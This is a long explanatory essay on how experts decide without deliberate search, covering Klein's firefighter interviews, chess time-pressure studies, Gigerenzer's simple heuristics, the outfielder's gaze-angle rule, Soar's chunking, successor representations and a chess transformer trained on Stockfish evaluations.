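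The lieutenant failed to think of the rope, and when he imagined using the belt, he did not notice that it was too big. Taking the first option that seems to work when imagined is fast, but the result depends on which options come to mind and how accurately the person imagines them.

### How much weight the interviews can bear

All this evidence comes from memory. Nineteen of the 32 incidents had taken place within the previous year, but four were more than five years old, and one, a hotel fire, went back 15 years. Klein and colleagues had some reason to trust the accounts, since earlier research had found that people report unusual events at work more fully and accurately than routine ones. But someone can remember a fire vividly without accurately remembering what they were thinking. One officer gave three interviews and never described any incident step by step. The interviewers felt that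 he had remembered each one as a single key experience and forgotten the rest.

The coding is a weakness too. Working through an incident took three to seven hours, so the team decided not to formally test whether two people would code the same account the same way. Instead, a colleague read and criticized each analysis, and the two principal investigators then reviewed it. This may have caught mistakes, but agreement reached through discussion doesn't show that people would have agreed independently. The report is also slightly inconsistent about its main result. Its table lists 18 decisions in which the officer deliberated, but according to the discussion, officers compared options in only 16.

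The alternatives that interviewers supplied cause a more serious problem. If an officer saw only one course of action and an interviewer pointed out another, the team counted a decision point at which the officer, by his own account, had compared nothing. The more such points the interviewers found, the higher the share of decisions without comparison would be. The 81% therefore depends partly on how finely the team divided each incident. Nor can we conclude from it that experts handle four out of five *hard* decisions by recognition, because many of the 156 decisions were routine.

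Klein and colleagues say that they probed for deliberation first. They asked each officer about rules, calculations and rival options, and accepted another description of the decision only when they could not get one in those terms. The officers firmly rejected the suggestion that they had weighed alternatives. The interviewers also avoided asking why an officer had done something, because the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had shown that people often give mistaken explanations of their own behaviour. Instead, they asked what he had been seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment. The researchers had expected to hear about comparisons, which is a good answer to the charge that the officers told them what they wanted to hear.

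This evidence does less to rule out comparison that the officers were unaware of. Klein later admitted that he could not exclude it, but argued in a book with colleagues that anyone who claims it occurred must prove it. He also doubted that people could do a full analysis in under a minute. That is a fair reply to a critic who merely supposes a hidden comparison, but nobody observed the officers matching situations to prototypes either. The researchers inferred this from what the officers knew and how quickly they acted, so their claim needs independent evidence as much as the critic's does.

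The interviews also can't establish that the first option is usually a good one, because the researchers were studying how the officers decided, and nobody independently graded whether their actions were correct. In the original report, Klein and colleagues describe the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

### Later studies of the model

Klein and his associates later studied other groups and tested their coding. In one check, coders agreed on 87% to 94% of cases. This removes much of the doubt about whether the categories could be applied consistently, but not the doubt about the original codings. The share of decisions made without comparing options was lower than in the first study.

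| Who made the decisions | Decision points | Share handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced fire commanders | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The coders classed a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had compared two options, even briefly, so these figures may understate how often people relied on recognition. Among experienced fire commanders, recognition fell from about 80% of decisions in the first study, which included trivial decisions, to 58% in the second, which counted only non-routine command decisions. Recognition was still the most common way of deciding in the second study, but the commanders compared options in roughly two cases out of five.

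The figures are also weak evidence that recognition distinguishes experts from novices. The gap between experienced and novice fire commanders is 12 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with so few decisions. The coders attributed 42% of the tank platoon leaders' decisions to recognition, yet these leaders were cadets in their first ten days of training, who could hardly have learned many patterns. Some of them may have done the first thing they thought of, which looks the same to a coder as an expert's recognition. Experts should differ from novices in how good their first idea is.

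To rely less on memory, Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey studied British incident commanders using video filmed from the commander's point of view. They had the footage coded independently and also used it to guide the commanders' recollections. The commanders departed markedly from the normative models of decision making behind their official guidance. This supports Klein's complaint about such models, although people can depart from official guidance in many ways without following Klein's model.

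A related project at Cardiff University trained experienced commanders to run through a quick mental checklist once they had an action in mind. The checklist covered their goals, the consequences they expected, and whether the benefits justified the risks. FireRescue1 reported that this fairly short training markedly affected how they made decisions, which suggests that they had not already been checking each action explicitly against their goals.

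Chess offers a better test of how good an expert's first idea is, because a computer can grade every move. If strong players rely mainly on fast recognition, having less time to think should not hurt their play much. An early comparison that Klein took part in seemed to support this. Three masters played about as well in very fast games as in slower ones, while three weaker players got worse. But Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, point out that the sample was tiny. The expert's grades for the moves also did not distinguish the masters from the weaker players in the slower games, although the players' chess ratings implied that the masters should have won nearly every game.

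Vidulich and Tsang studied a much stronger group, 20 grandmasters who had played both a standard and a blitz tournament in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee in 1998 or 1999. They compared games between the same opponents at an average of three minutes a move and at seven and a half seconds a move. A chess program measured how far each move fell short of the best one it could find, in units worth about one pawn. The average shortfall rose from 0.20 in the standard games to 0.38 in the blitz games, and 18 of the 20 players did worse at the faster speed. The share of moves that fell short at all rose from 20% to 27%. Vidulich and Tsang also examined world championship games between seven champions, and concluded that elite players deliberate when a position requires it and rely on intuition when they can.

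These results are hard to reconcile with the view that expertise is almost entirely recognition, but they are less of a problem for Klein's model. The model includes mental simulation, which takes time, and it predicts that the first option will be workable, not that it will be the best. Even in blitz, players chose a move that the program could not improve on nearly three-quarters of the time. Klein also expects more analysis when a problem has many possible combinations, as chess does. But the study does show that even the best players in the world play better when they have more time to think, so stopping at the first workable option sometimes means missing a better one.

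Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) tested the first option more directly in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*. They followed up a 2022 experiment by Medvegy and colleagues with 34 players, some of them grandmasters. In that experiment, the first move that came to mind tended to be better than the second, and the second better than the third. Raab and colleagues recruited 92 mostly weaker players. Each player saw four positions and had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four minutes to calculate and pick a final move.

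Among these players, the first move they thought of was not reliably better than the later ones. Raab and colleagues conclude that trusting one's first idea helps only at higher levels of skill, as one would expect from Klein's model if experience makes the first option good. However, the players saw only four positions, and their first moves scored slightly higher on average, so the study could have missed a small advantage. The researchers had also predicted that stronger players would list fewer candidate moves, but stronger players tended to list more. After four minutes of calculation, players chose the move they had first thought of only 37% of the time.

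## The case that simple rules fitted to the environment are enough

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues offer an explanation other than stored experience for how experts act well with little thought. They argue that a very simple rule can do well, with little information or calculation, if it fits the environment in which a person uses it. Their research programme, ecological rationality, studies which rules fit which environments.

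Gigerenzer and his colleagues build each simple rule from three parts: a search rule for what information to look for and in what order, a stopping rule for when to stop looking, and a decision rule for making a choice based on what was found. The search is for information rather than actions, so a person can follow a simple rule without any means-ends search.

### Take-the-best

The best-known rule of this kind, take-the-best, is for judging which of two things scores higher on something a person can't observe directly. In the standard example, someone has to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They know a few facts, or cues, about each city, such as whether it is a state capital or has a team in the top football league. Some cues are better guides than others, and the validity of a cue measures how often it points the right way:

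validity = R / (R + W)

Among the pairs in which only one city has the feature, R is the number of pairs in which that city is the larger one, and W is the number in which it is the smaller. When Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tried the rule on Germany's larger cities in 1996, a top-league team had a validity of 0.87. Someone using take-the-best goes through these steps:

1. Look at the most valid cue.
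2. If only one of the cities has the feature, stop and choose that city.
3. Otherwise, move to the next most valid cue. If no cues are left, guess.

Suppose a person is asked whether Leverkusen or Göttingen is larger. Neither is the national capital or a major trade-fair city, so the first two cues don't separate them. Only Leverkusen has a top-league team, so the person stops there and correctly answers Leverkusen. Göttingen has a famous old university, which usually suggests a larger city, but the person never reaches that cue.

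Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the rule with multiple regression, which gives each cue its own weight and adds up the weighted cues, and with tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option. Their test, in the book *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), used 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices and high-school dropout rates.

| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on cases it had learned from | Correct on new cases |
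|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression gave the best account of the cases it had seen and the worst predictions of new ones. The differences are small, but it is surprising that a rule that ignores most of the information should come out ahead at all. The explanation is that a method can go wrong in two ways:

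expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's estimates are off on average, over many samples of data. Variance is how much they vary from one sample to the next. Noise is whatever no method could predict. Suppose one method has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, and another has no bias but a variance of 9. Leaving noise aside, the first has an error of 2² + 1 = 5 and the second an error of 9, so the biased method predicts better. Regression has to estimate many weights, and with few cases the weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Take-the-best only has to get the order of the cues roughly right. With enough data, regression's variance shrinks and the simpler rule tends to lose its advantage.

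Take-the-best also loses little when some cues matter far more than others. If the ideal weights are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, the later cues combined can never outweigh an earlier one, so looking at them would not change the answer.

These results are strong evidence against the assumption that more information and more calculation always help, but weaker evidence for ignoring information altogether. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love treated simple rules of this kind as extreme settings of a statistical method that can reduce the weight given to information by any amount. The method predicted best at intermediate settings, which gave some information less weight without discarding it.

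Some evidence suggests that experts use take-the-best. Klein (2015), in *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, discusses a study in which Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami asked people which of two homes a burglar would be more likely to target. The judgments of experienced burglars and police officers fitted take-the-best, while those of novices fitted a rule that weighs and adds all the cues. A later study of airport customs officers found much the same contrast. In the burglary study, however, the burglars relied on whether there was an alarm, while the police relied on whether the ground-floor doors and windows gave easy access.

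None of these experts had to search for means to an end to make the judgment. But the rule works only for a particular question, because a cue's validity depends on what the person wants to know. Having a football team may be a good sign that a city is large but a poor sign that it is cheap. Someone who starts looking for a cheap city has to reorder the cues, and nothing in take-the-best prompts them to do so.

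### How to catch a ball without predicting where it will land

Take-the-best produces a judgment, while the question about experts is mainly about action. The favourite example of a simple rule for action comes from baseball, where an outfielder has to run to a ball that is in the air for several seconds. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out that the outfielder can get to the ball without first working out where it will land.

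Suppose that there is no air resistance and that the ball starts and finishes at eye level. It travels towards the fielder at a horizontal speed *v* and stays up for *T* seconds. After *t* seconds its height is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a fielder standing at the landing point, the horizontal distance to the ball is *v*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of his gaze angle, the angle at which he looks up at the ball, is the height divided by the distance:

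tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt* / (2*v*)

The remaining time cancels out, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. For a fielder in the wrong place it doesn't cancel. With *v* = 15 m/s and a flight of four seconds, the ball lands 60 m away, and fielders who stand still see the following:

| Seconds after the hit | At the landing point | 5 m too deep | 5 m too shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
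| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.47 |

For the fielder who is too deep, the rise slows down, with the tangent gaining 0.29 in the first second and only 0.18 in the third. For the one who is too shallow, it speeds up, with gains of 0.37 in the first second and 0.69 in the third. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* describes the same pattern in terms of optical acceleration, which is how quickly the rise speeds up or slows down. If it is negative, the ball will land in front of the fielder, and if it is positive, the ball will go over his head.

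The fielder can therefore run in when the rise slows and back when it quickens. To see why this takes him to the ball, suppose he keeps the tangent rising at a constant rate *c*. Then the height divided by the distance equals *ct*, and so

distance = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / (*ct*) = *g*(*T* − *t*) / (2*c*)

The distance shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time *T*, when the ball comes down. The fielder who began 5 m too deep would run in at 1.25 m/s and see the tangent rise by 0.30 every second. He doesn't need to know the ball's speed, the length of its flight or the strength of gravity. More generally, the ball's height falls to zero as it lands, so the ratio of height to distance can stay above zero only if the distance falls to zero too. Gigerenzer's popular version works for the same reason. In it, a fielder watches a high ball and runs so that "the angle of gaze remains constant".

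This rule covers only balls hit straight at the fielder. For balls hit to one side, McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2006) added a second rule about how fast he turns to keep the ball in view. They could not distinguish their simulated fielder's paths from those of real fielders chasing the same balls. A rival theory holds that the fielder runs so that the ball seems to travel in a straight line across his view. Chapman's proof is also idealized, since real balls don't follow parabolas and fielders seldom run at constant speed, as *How soccer players head the ball* points out.

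### Tests against prediction

On most fly balls, a fielder who follows Chapman's rule and one who predicts the landing point end up in the same place, so researchers have looked for balls that would send them to different places. Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren used virtual reality to show balls on physically impossible paths to eight men and four women, all experienced players (Los Angeles Times, 2010). The players' movements fitted Chapman's rule better than the straight-line theory, and Fink and colleagues concluded that vision guides the running "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory". Brown University (2010), where the team worked, announced that prediction has little to do with catching a fly ball.

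Fielders also seem to follow the rule when catching pop-ups, which are balls hit almost straight up that can follow paths very unlike a parabola. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite evidence for this. A fielder who ran to a landing point calculated from a normal trajectory would end up in the wrong place on such a path.

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, argued that the earlier tests had not ruled out prediction. Their rival model estimates the landing point and the remaining time from what the fielder sees, the ball's size and the strength of gravity, and updates both estimates as he runs. Under normal gravity, it predicts nearly the same paths as Chapman's rule, so Fink and colleagues could not have told the two apart. Aguado and López-Moliner therefore varied gravity in virtual reality and analysed data from 11 people, who each ran after about 900 balls under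 normal gravity or gravity 10% weaker or stronger.

Someone who partly expects normal gravity should overestimate how long a ball in stronger gravity will stay up and how far it will carry. They should therefore drift back, away from the ball, and the participants did. A simulated fielder using Chapman's rule did not reproduce this pattern, even when Aguado and López-Moliner added adjustable parameters. The predictive model fitted best with about a fifth of the weight on normal gravity and the rest on the simulated gravity. Participants also misjudged when the ball would arrive, in the direction the model predicted.

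This is good evidence that people use some knowledge of gravity when they run. But the task may have encouraged prediction. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to press a button when they thought it would land and got no feedback. Chapman's rule works by correcting errors up to the last moment and gives no arrival time. Prediction matters more when people can't see the ball. *Catching What We Can't See* (Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti, 2012) found that people intercepting a hidden fly ball relied mostly on predictions, which they based on gravity and on any unusual flights they had already seen.

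Even if fielders turn out to predict where the ball will land, that would not show that they search for means. In the model by Aguado and López-Moliner, the fielder gets the speed he needs by dividing the estimated distance to the landing point by the estimated time left, without ever comparing possible runs.

### What the rule represents

A fielder who runs by Chapman's rule does well on William James's test, up to a point. He gets to the ball from many starting positions and through gusts of wind, so he "wants" to reach it in Soares's sense, but he doesn't represent where it will land. Andrew Wilson and Sabrina Golonka, in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (2013), describe this as prospective control, in which the fielder only has to move in a certain way relative to the ball's current motion. His one target is to see the ball rise steadily. That target is a modest kind of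 represented end, like the setting on a thermostat, because changing it would change how he runs, but it is not the end of catching the ball.

The difference shows when something gets in the way, such as a teammate who has fallen between the fielder and the ball. A real fielder goes round, but one with nothing but the rule would have no reason to and would press on like James's iron filings.

The rule also leaves open whether to try for the catch. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) say in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* that it does not cover whether a ball is catchable, and they found that people don't base that judgment on optical acceleration. Sometimes a fielder shouldn't catch a ball even if he can. Suppose the score is tied in the last inning, the other team has a runner on third base with one out, and the batter hits a long foul ball. If the fielder catches it, the runner can run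 home and probably win the game, but if he lets it drop, the runner has to stay on third. A fielder who lets it drop is still just as good at running to fly balls, but something other than the catching rule has to register that a catch would not get him what he wants in this case.

### Catching rules as optimal policies

A fielder who appears to follow the catching rule might actually be planning well. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) simulated a fielder who knows none of the catching rules. He has an uncertain estimate of where he and the ball are, which gets worse when he looks away. He can run faster forwards than backwards, within limits based on Usain Bolt's sprints and the world records for running backwards. At every moment, he plans the sequence of movements that he expects to minimise a combination of his final distance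 from the ball, his uncertainty and the energy he uses. He makes the first movement, looks again and plans anew.

When this simulated fielder had time to keep the ball in view, his runs satisfied Chapman's rule, the rules for sideways movement and the straight-line theory all at once, about as precisely as human fielders' runs had. He neither observes nor represents any of the angles in these rules, as Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) stress in *Computational elements of natural vision*, so a fielder's runs can fit a rule that the fielder isn't following.

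Belousov and colleagues then sent the ball too far over the simulated fielder's head for him to reach it while running backwards. He turned away, sprinted to where he expected the ball to land, and looked round for it on the way. None of the rules described his run, even at the end when he was watching the ball again. Willie Mays made his famous catch in the 1954 World Series in much this way, turning his back on the ball and running straight towards the centre-field fence. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* cites an argument by Chodosh and colleagues that fielders like Mays generally look, predict, run at full speed and wait. The simulation suggests instead that running without watching the ball works better when reaction times are long and predictions are reliable, while frequent looks work better when the ball's flight is unpredictable.

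*Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) reaches a similar result for a simpler problem, where the target moves in a straight line at constant speed. The best policy can range from heading directly for the predicted meeting point to chasing the target's current position, depending on what the pursuer gains by staying close along the way.

This weakens the case that a fielder's curved run shows the absence of planning, but it doesn't show that fielders plan. Belousov and colleagues call their explanation computational-level, meaning that it describes the problem a fielder solves and what a good solution looks like. A brain might reach that solution by planning afresh many times a second, or by following a simple rule that evolution and practice have shaped to give nearly the same result. Only the first would be search at the moment of action. Balls that force a fielder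 to look away are the most informative, because Chapman's rule can't guide him while he can't see the ball. If he still gets there, he must have some estimate of where it is going.

### Take-the-first

Chapman's rule doesn't cover choices between different kinds of action, such as passing and shooting. For these, the psychologists Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab proposed a rule called take-the-first in 2003. An experienced player lets options come to mind, starting with the one that past experience connects most strongly with the present situation. The player stops after a few and usually chooses the first.

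Johnson and Raab tested this by showing handball players video of an attack, freezing the picture, and asking what the player with the ball should do. The players named the first option they thought of, then any others, and finally picked the one they thought best. They came up with only a few options each time and picked their first in about 60% of cases. Later options tended to be worse. This supports the rule, although players may be reluctant to drop an option they have just named aloud.

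Klein and three colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about chess in 1995. They asked 16 players at two levels of skill to think aloud about four positions, and had grandmasters rate the moves. The first moves the players thought of were much better than moves picked at random from all the legal ones. That is a low standard, because most legal moves are poor and even a modest player never considers them. The comparison also doesn't show whether the first move was better than the player's second or third.

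Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* They divided 34 players into masters, experts and advanced players, and two grandmasters scored the moves from 1 to 5 with help from a chess program. Only the masters' first moves were reliably better than their later ones. The masters also listed more moves on average than the others, although Medvegy and colleagues had expected them to list fewer. The masters did about as well in 15 seconds as after several minutes, while the weaker groups improved with more time. But there were only ten masters and four positions, and the evidence that extra time helped the groups differently was inconclusive. The 20 grandmasters in Vidulich and Tsang's study of the Wijk aan Zee tournaments, by contrast, played worse in blitz games than in standard ones.

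In the follow-up with 92 mostly weaker players, Raab and colleagues found no clear advantage for the first move. They still conclude that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with average scores on the five-point scale of 2.3 under time pressure and 2.9 without it. Players kept their first move in 47% of the strategic positions, which called for a long-term plan, but in only 28% of the tactical ones, where a single mistake can lose the game. Take-the-first therefore seems to describe very strong players, and people who have to act at once, better than it describes ordinary players with time to calculate.

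Raab and colleagues open their paper with a remark by the German grandmaster Vincent Keymer. He says that when he sees a position he knows, he knows by feeling what to do, and "I do not need to think about what I want to achieve". This is a very direct report of expertise without explicit goals. But it covers only positions he knows, and he could still have an aim without needing to think about it.

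### Rules and stored experience

Gigerenzer and Klein both defend intuition, but they mean different things by it. According to Klein, Gigerenzer's group sees intuition as the use of general-purpose rules that even a novice can benefit from, while Klein's own group sees it as a large store of particular patterns that only experience can supply. He suggests that a study of burglars should ask how they recognize that a house is easy to enter. They might notice a bush that hides a window, or a second-floor window that is slightly open and within reach of a tall, athletic person. A list of cues such as "alarm" and "ground-floor access" leaves out the skill of spotting such details.

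Take-the-first lies between the two views. The rule is simply to choose the first option that comes to mind, but how well it works depends on the experience that brings that option to mind first. A novice following the same rule would often do badly. Chapman's rule depends much less on past cases. It works for a ball on a path the fielder has never seen, provided he can keep watching it and run fast enough.

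Intuition based on stored patterns should therefore fail when a situation resembles none of them or resembles the wrong one, while intuition based on a general rule should fail when the environment loses the structure that made the rule work, even if the situation looks familiar. For example, Chapman's rule doesn't help an outfielder who loses the ball in the sun, even if he has caught thousands of fly balls.

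## The case that the search was done earlier and stored

Herbert Simon, who helped create the theory of means-ends search, did not think expert intuition counted against it. In his account, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information contains the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the mistakes of intuition and Klein spent much of his studying its successes, but both accepted Simon's definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

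Simon had studied intuition in chess players, and in 1973 he and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces. Recognizing these patterns lets the master find a good move without working out every continuation. Strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn that many, or between 14 and 27 new patterns a day.

A chess master who now sees a good move at a glance may have worked it out slowly years before, or learned it from someone who had. The same could be true of fire commanders, who have fought many fires and, as Kahneman and Klein suppose, imagined many more during years of thinking and talking about the job. If so, they are using remembered results of *relocated search*, which is search done before the moment of action. Their example would then show that an agent can act competently without searching on the spot, but not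 that anyone can become competent without search.

Simon's definition doesn't explain how a good response became attached to a pattern. A computer program that Newell helped develop shows one way this could happen.

### How Soar turns search into recognition

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, is a framework for building AI agents. An agent built in Soar uses stored rules to choose between operators, the actions of Newell and Simon's theory. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that the agent acts at once if its rules settle on one operator. If they don't, it has reached an *impasse*. Suppose, to adapt one of his examples, that a robot in a hall wants to get to an office:

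1. The robot's rules propose going through the kitchen door or the library door, but no rule favours either one, so it reaches an impasse.
2. Soar opens a *substate*, a separate workspace in which the robot has the subgoal of choosing a door.
3. The robot searches. It uses its internal model of the building to imagine what lies beyond each door, and what lies beyond that, until it finds a route to the office through the library.
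4. The robot records that the library door is better. This settles the original choice, so the substate closes and the robot sets off.
5. Soar traces the reasoning back to the facts it depended on and stores a new rule: in the hall, when the office is the goal, prefer the library door.

Soar's developers call the last step *chunking*. The next time the robot is in the hall and has the goal of reaching the office, the new rule fires immediately and there is no impasse. Anyone who began studying the robot at that point would see it recognize what to do without searching.

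The rule leaves out facts the reasoning didn't use, such as the colour of the walls, so it still works after somebody repaints the hall. Stored search can therefore cover situations that are new in unimportant ways. Chunking removes the search, but the robot still has to represent its goal. The rule includes the goal because the reasoning depended on which room the robot was trying to reach, so it doesn't fire if the robot is trying to reach the garage instead.

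When no stored rule settles the choice, Soar searches again, much as the lieutenant on the overpass did after ruling out the standard devices. But a robot with an outdated rule doesn't search, because the rule still settles the choice. If someone has bricked up the passage between the library and the office, the rule still sends the robot to the library, and the robot detects the problem only when it gets stuck. Laird writes that the rules are correct relative to the reasoning that produced them, but that reasoning may have relied on a map that is now wrong.

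Soar shows that search can turn into recognition, but not that people become experts this way. Soar stores a rule after working through a problem once, whereas a chess master needs years of practice.

### What an agent can store

Practice might produce something other than rules of this kind. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, distinguish several possibilities, which differ in how they adapt to change.

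Suppose a firefighter who needs water stands where a corridor divides. The left branch leads to a large pump worth 10 and the right branch to a small pump worth 4. She has walked both many times.

She might have cached only the values, 10 for left and 4 for right, with no record of the pumps. She would then go left because 10 is more than 4.

Or she might have stored a *successor representation*, which keeps where an action leads separate from how good it is to be there. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* traces the idea to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. The value of a state *s* is

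V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s′*) × R(*s′*)

The sum runs over all states *s′*. R(*s′*) is the reward at *s′*, and M(*s*, *s′*) measures how often the agent expects to visit *s′* after starting from *s*, with later visits counting for less. A visit *t* steps ahead counts as γ*ᵗ*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a visit that is sure to happen two steps ahead counts as 0.81.

We can ignore this discount for the pumps and treat each branch as a state. M is then 1 for the left branch paired with the large pump and for the right branch paired with the small pump, and 0 for the other two pairings. This gives V(left) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10 and V(right) = 0 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 4.

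Finally, she might have stored a map of which places connect directly to which, along with the value of each pump. She then has to plan by following the connections in her head to see where each branch ends. Only this method requires a search when she chooses.

In normal conditions, all three methods send her left. Now suppose the large pump runs dry. Later it works again, but builders have swapped the corridors, so the left branch leads to the small pump and the right branch to the large one. A colleague announces each change over the radio, and she has to choose before walking either branch again.

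| What she has stored | When the large pump is dry | When the corridors are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Goes left and gets 0 | Goes left and gets 4 |
| Successor representation | Goes right and gets 4 | Goes left and gets 4 |
| Map, used for planning | Goes right and gets 4 | Goes right and gets 10 |

If she relies on cached values, she can't use either announcement, because both are about pumps and corridors and she has stored only two numbers. She will keep choosing left until enough disappointing trips have lowered the stored value of going left.

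With a successor representation, she can set the reward at the large pump to 0. V(left) falls to 0, V(right) stays at 4, and she goes right. But M changes only as she walks the corridors. After the swap, it still links the left branch with the large pump, so V(left) is still 10 and she ends up at the small pump. She can't simply correct M when she hears about the swap, because in a real building M would sum up routes with many junctions, and she couldn't tell from a report about one junction which of M's numbers to change.

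With a map, she corrects the connections and works out the route again.

Whether a person who stores the results of earlier search still represents an end therefore depends on what they have stored. Cached values don't keep the end separate from the habit. The firefighter heads for a dry pump because going left used to get good results, and the two numbers don't record what those results were. A successor representation does keep the end separate. If the value of the pump changes, her behaviour changes immediately, so she has a represented end in the full sense, even though she doesn't search for a way to reach it.

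The successor representation also has a less obvious weakness, because M records where the agent can expect to go given its usual choices. Suppose a third pump stands in a side passage off the left corridor, and she never goes there because the pump has always been dry. Its entry in M is then close to 0. If she hears that the pump now works and is worth 20, the formula multiplies 20 by roughly 0, so she ignores it even though it is the best pump in the building.

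### What people seem to store

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested how people cope with changes like these. In their first experiment, 58 participants watched sequences of images that led in three steps to different rewards. The researchers then swapped either the rewards at the end or the links between the second and third steps. They showed participants only the later part of each changed sequence before asking which starting image they preferred.

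Someone relying on cached values would keep the old preference in both cases, and a planner would revise it equally in both. The participants changed their minds more when the rewards had changed than when the links had, as the successor representation predicts. But they still adjusted somewhat to changed links, and took longer to answer when they had to. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably combine stored predictions with some planning. They also suggested that people might update these predictions by replaying experiences during quiet periods, as some AI programs do. A commander who thinks over an old fire on the drive home could be doing something similar.

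In the second experiment, participants chose routes through the rooms of a castle. In one version, a new reward appeared in a place they previously had little reason to visit, as in the side passage example. Participants handled this change less well than an ordinary change of reward, which again fits the successor representation.

A later study did not reproduce this last result. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) adapted the task for 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them at a risky level. Participants looked for cash in a virtual apartment or for drinks in a virtual bar. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment coped far better with changed rewards than with changed routes. After a change of route, they were no more likely to switch than in a control condition where the best route stayed the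 same. But they coped just as well with a reward in a place they had rarely visited as with any other changed reward.

Musial and colleagues considered two explanations. The participants may have stored predictions that did not depend on their own habits, as if they expected to turn at random at every junction, so that no place would have an entry near 0. Or they may have been planners who learned about new rewards faster than about new routes. The first explanation fitted the data slightly better, but the researchers say they can't clearly separate the two. They also point out that participants responded faster after changed routes than after changed rewards, which would be strange if they were planning a new route. But people in the 2017 experiment were slower after changed links, so response times don't show which explanation is right.

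Both high-risk and low-risk drinkers seemed to rely more on cached values in the virtual bar, so the setting can affect whether people adjust their behaviour when an outcome changes.

These experiments make it plausible that people store something between a habit and a map. They tell us less about experts, who learn over many years, because the participants learned only a handful of routes in a short experiment. The experiments also give no reason to think that stored predictions always come from search. Momennejad's first group made no choices that affected what they saw during learning. According to *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, an agent can learn M by temporal difference learning, correcting its predictions a little after each step, without having to look for a way to reach anything. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) note in *Trial-by-trial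 learning of successor representations in human behavior* that researchers had often assumed that people learn this way but had largely not tested it.

### A chess network trained on another program's search

We can only guess how much search went into what human experts know, but the amount is on record for one chess program. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected 10 million games from the website Lichess. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through possible moves and replies, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years at a twentieth of a second each.

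Ruoss and colleagues then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, the program scores every legal move with the network and picks the one with the highest score. It compares all its options without explicitly working through the moves that might follow, which is almost the reverse of Klein's model.

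The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. It also solved 95% of 10,000 chess puzzles. The network must have learned something from Stockfish's search that it could apply to new positions, because memorizing positions wouldn't have been enough. Almost every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

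But some of Stockfish's strength was lost. In their tournament, Ruoss and colleagues also tested two other programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with search switched on and off.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, as used to train it | – | 2711 |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

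By the usual rating formula, a 412-point gap means the network would score only about 9% against the version of Stockfish that trained it. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero both gained more than 400 points when they could search during play. These programs played best when they combined stored knowledge with fresh search, and the same seems to have been true of the grandmasters at Wijk aan Zee.

The network is limited by what it was trained on. Its input is the current position without the moves that led to it, so it can't detect when repeating a position would produce a draw, and the researchers had to find a workaround. Like the cached values of the two corridors, its scores also have a goal built in, in this case winning. Someone who wanted to lose could pick the move with the lowest score, but the scores wouldn't help someone who wanted to keep both bishops until the end of the game.

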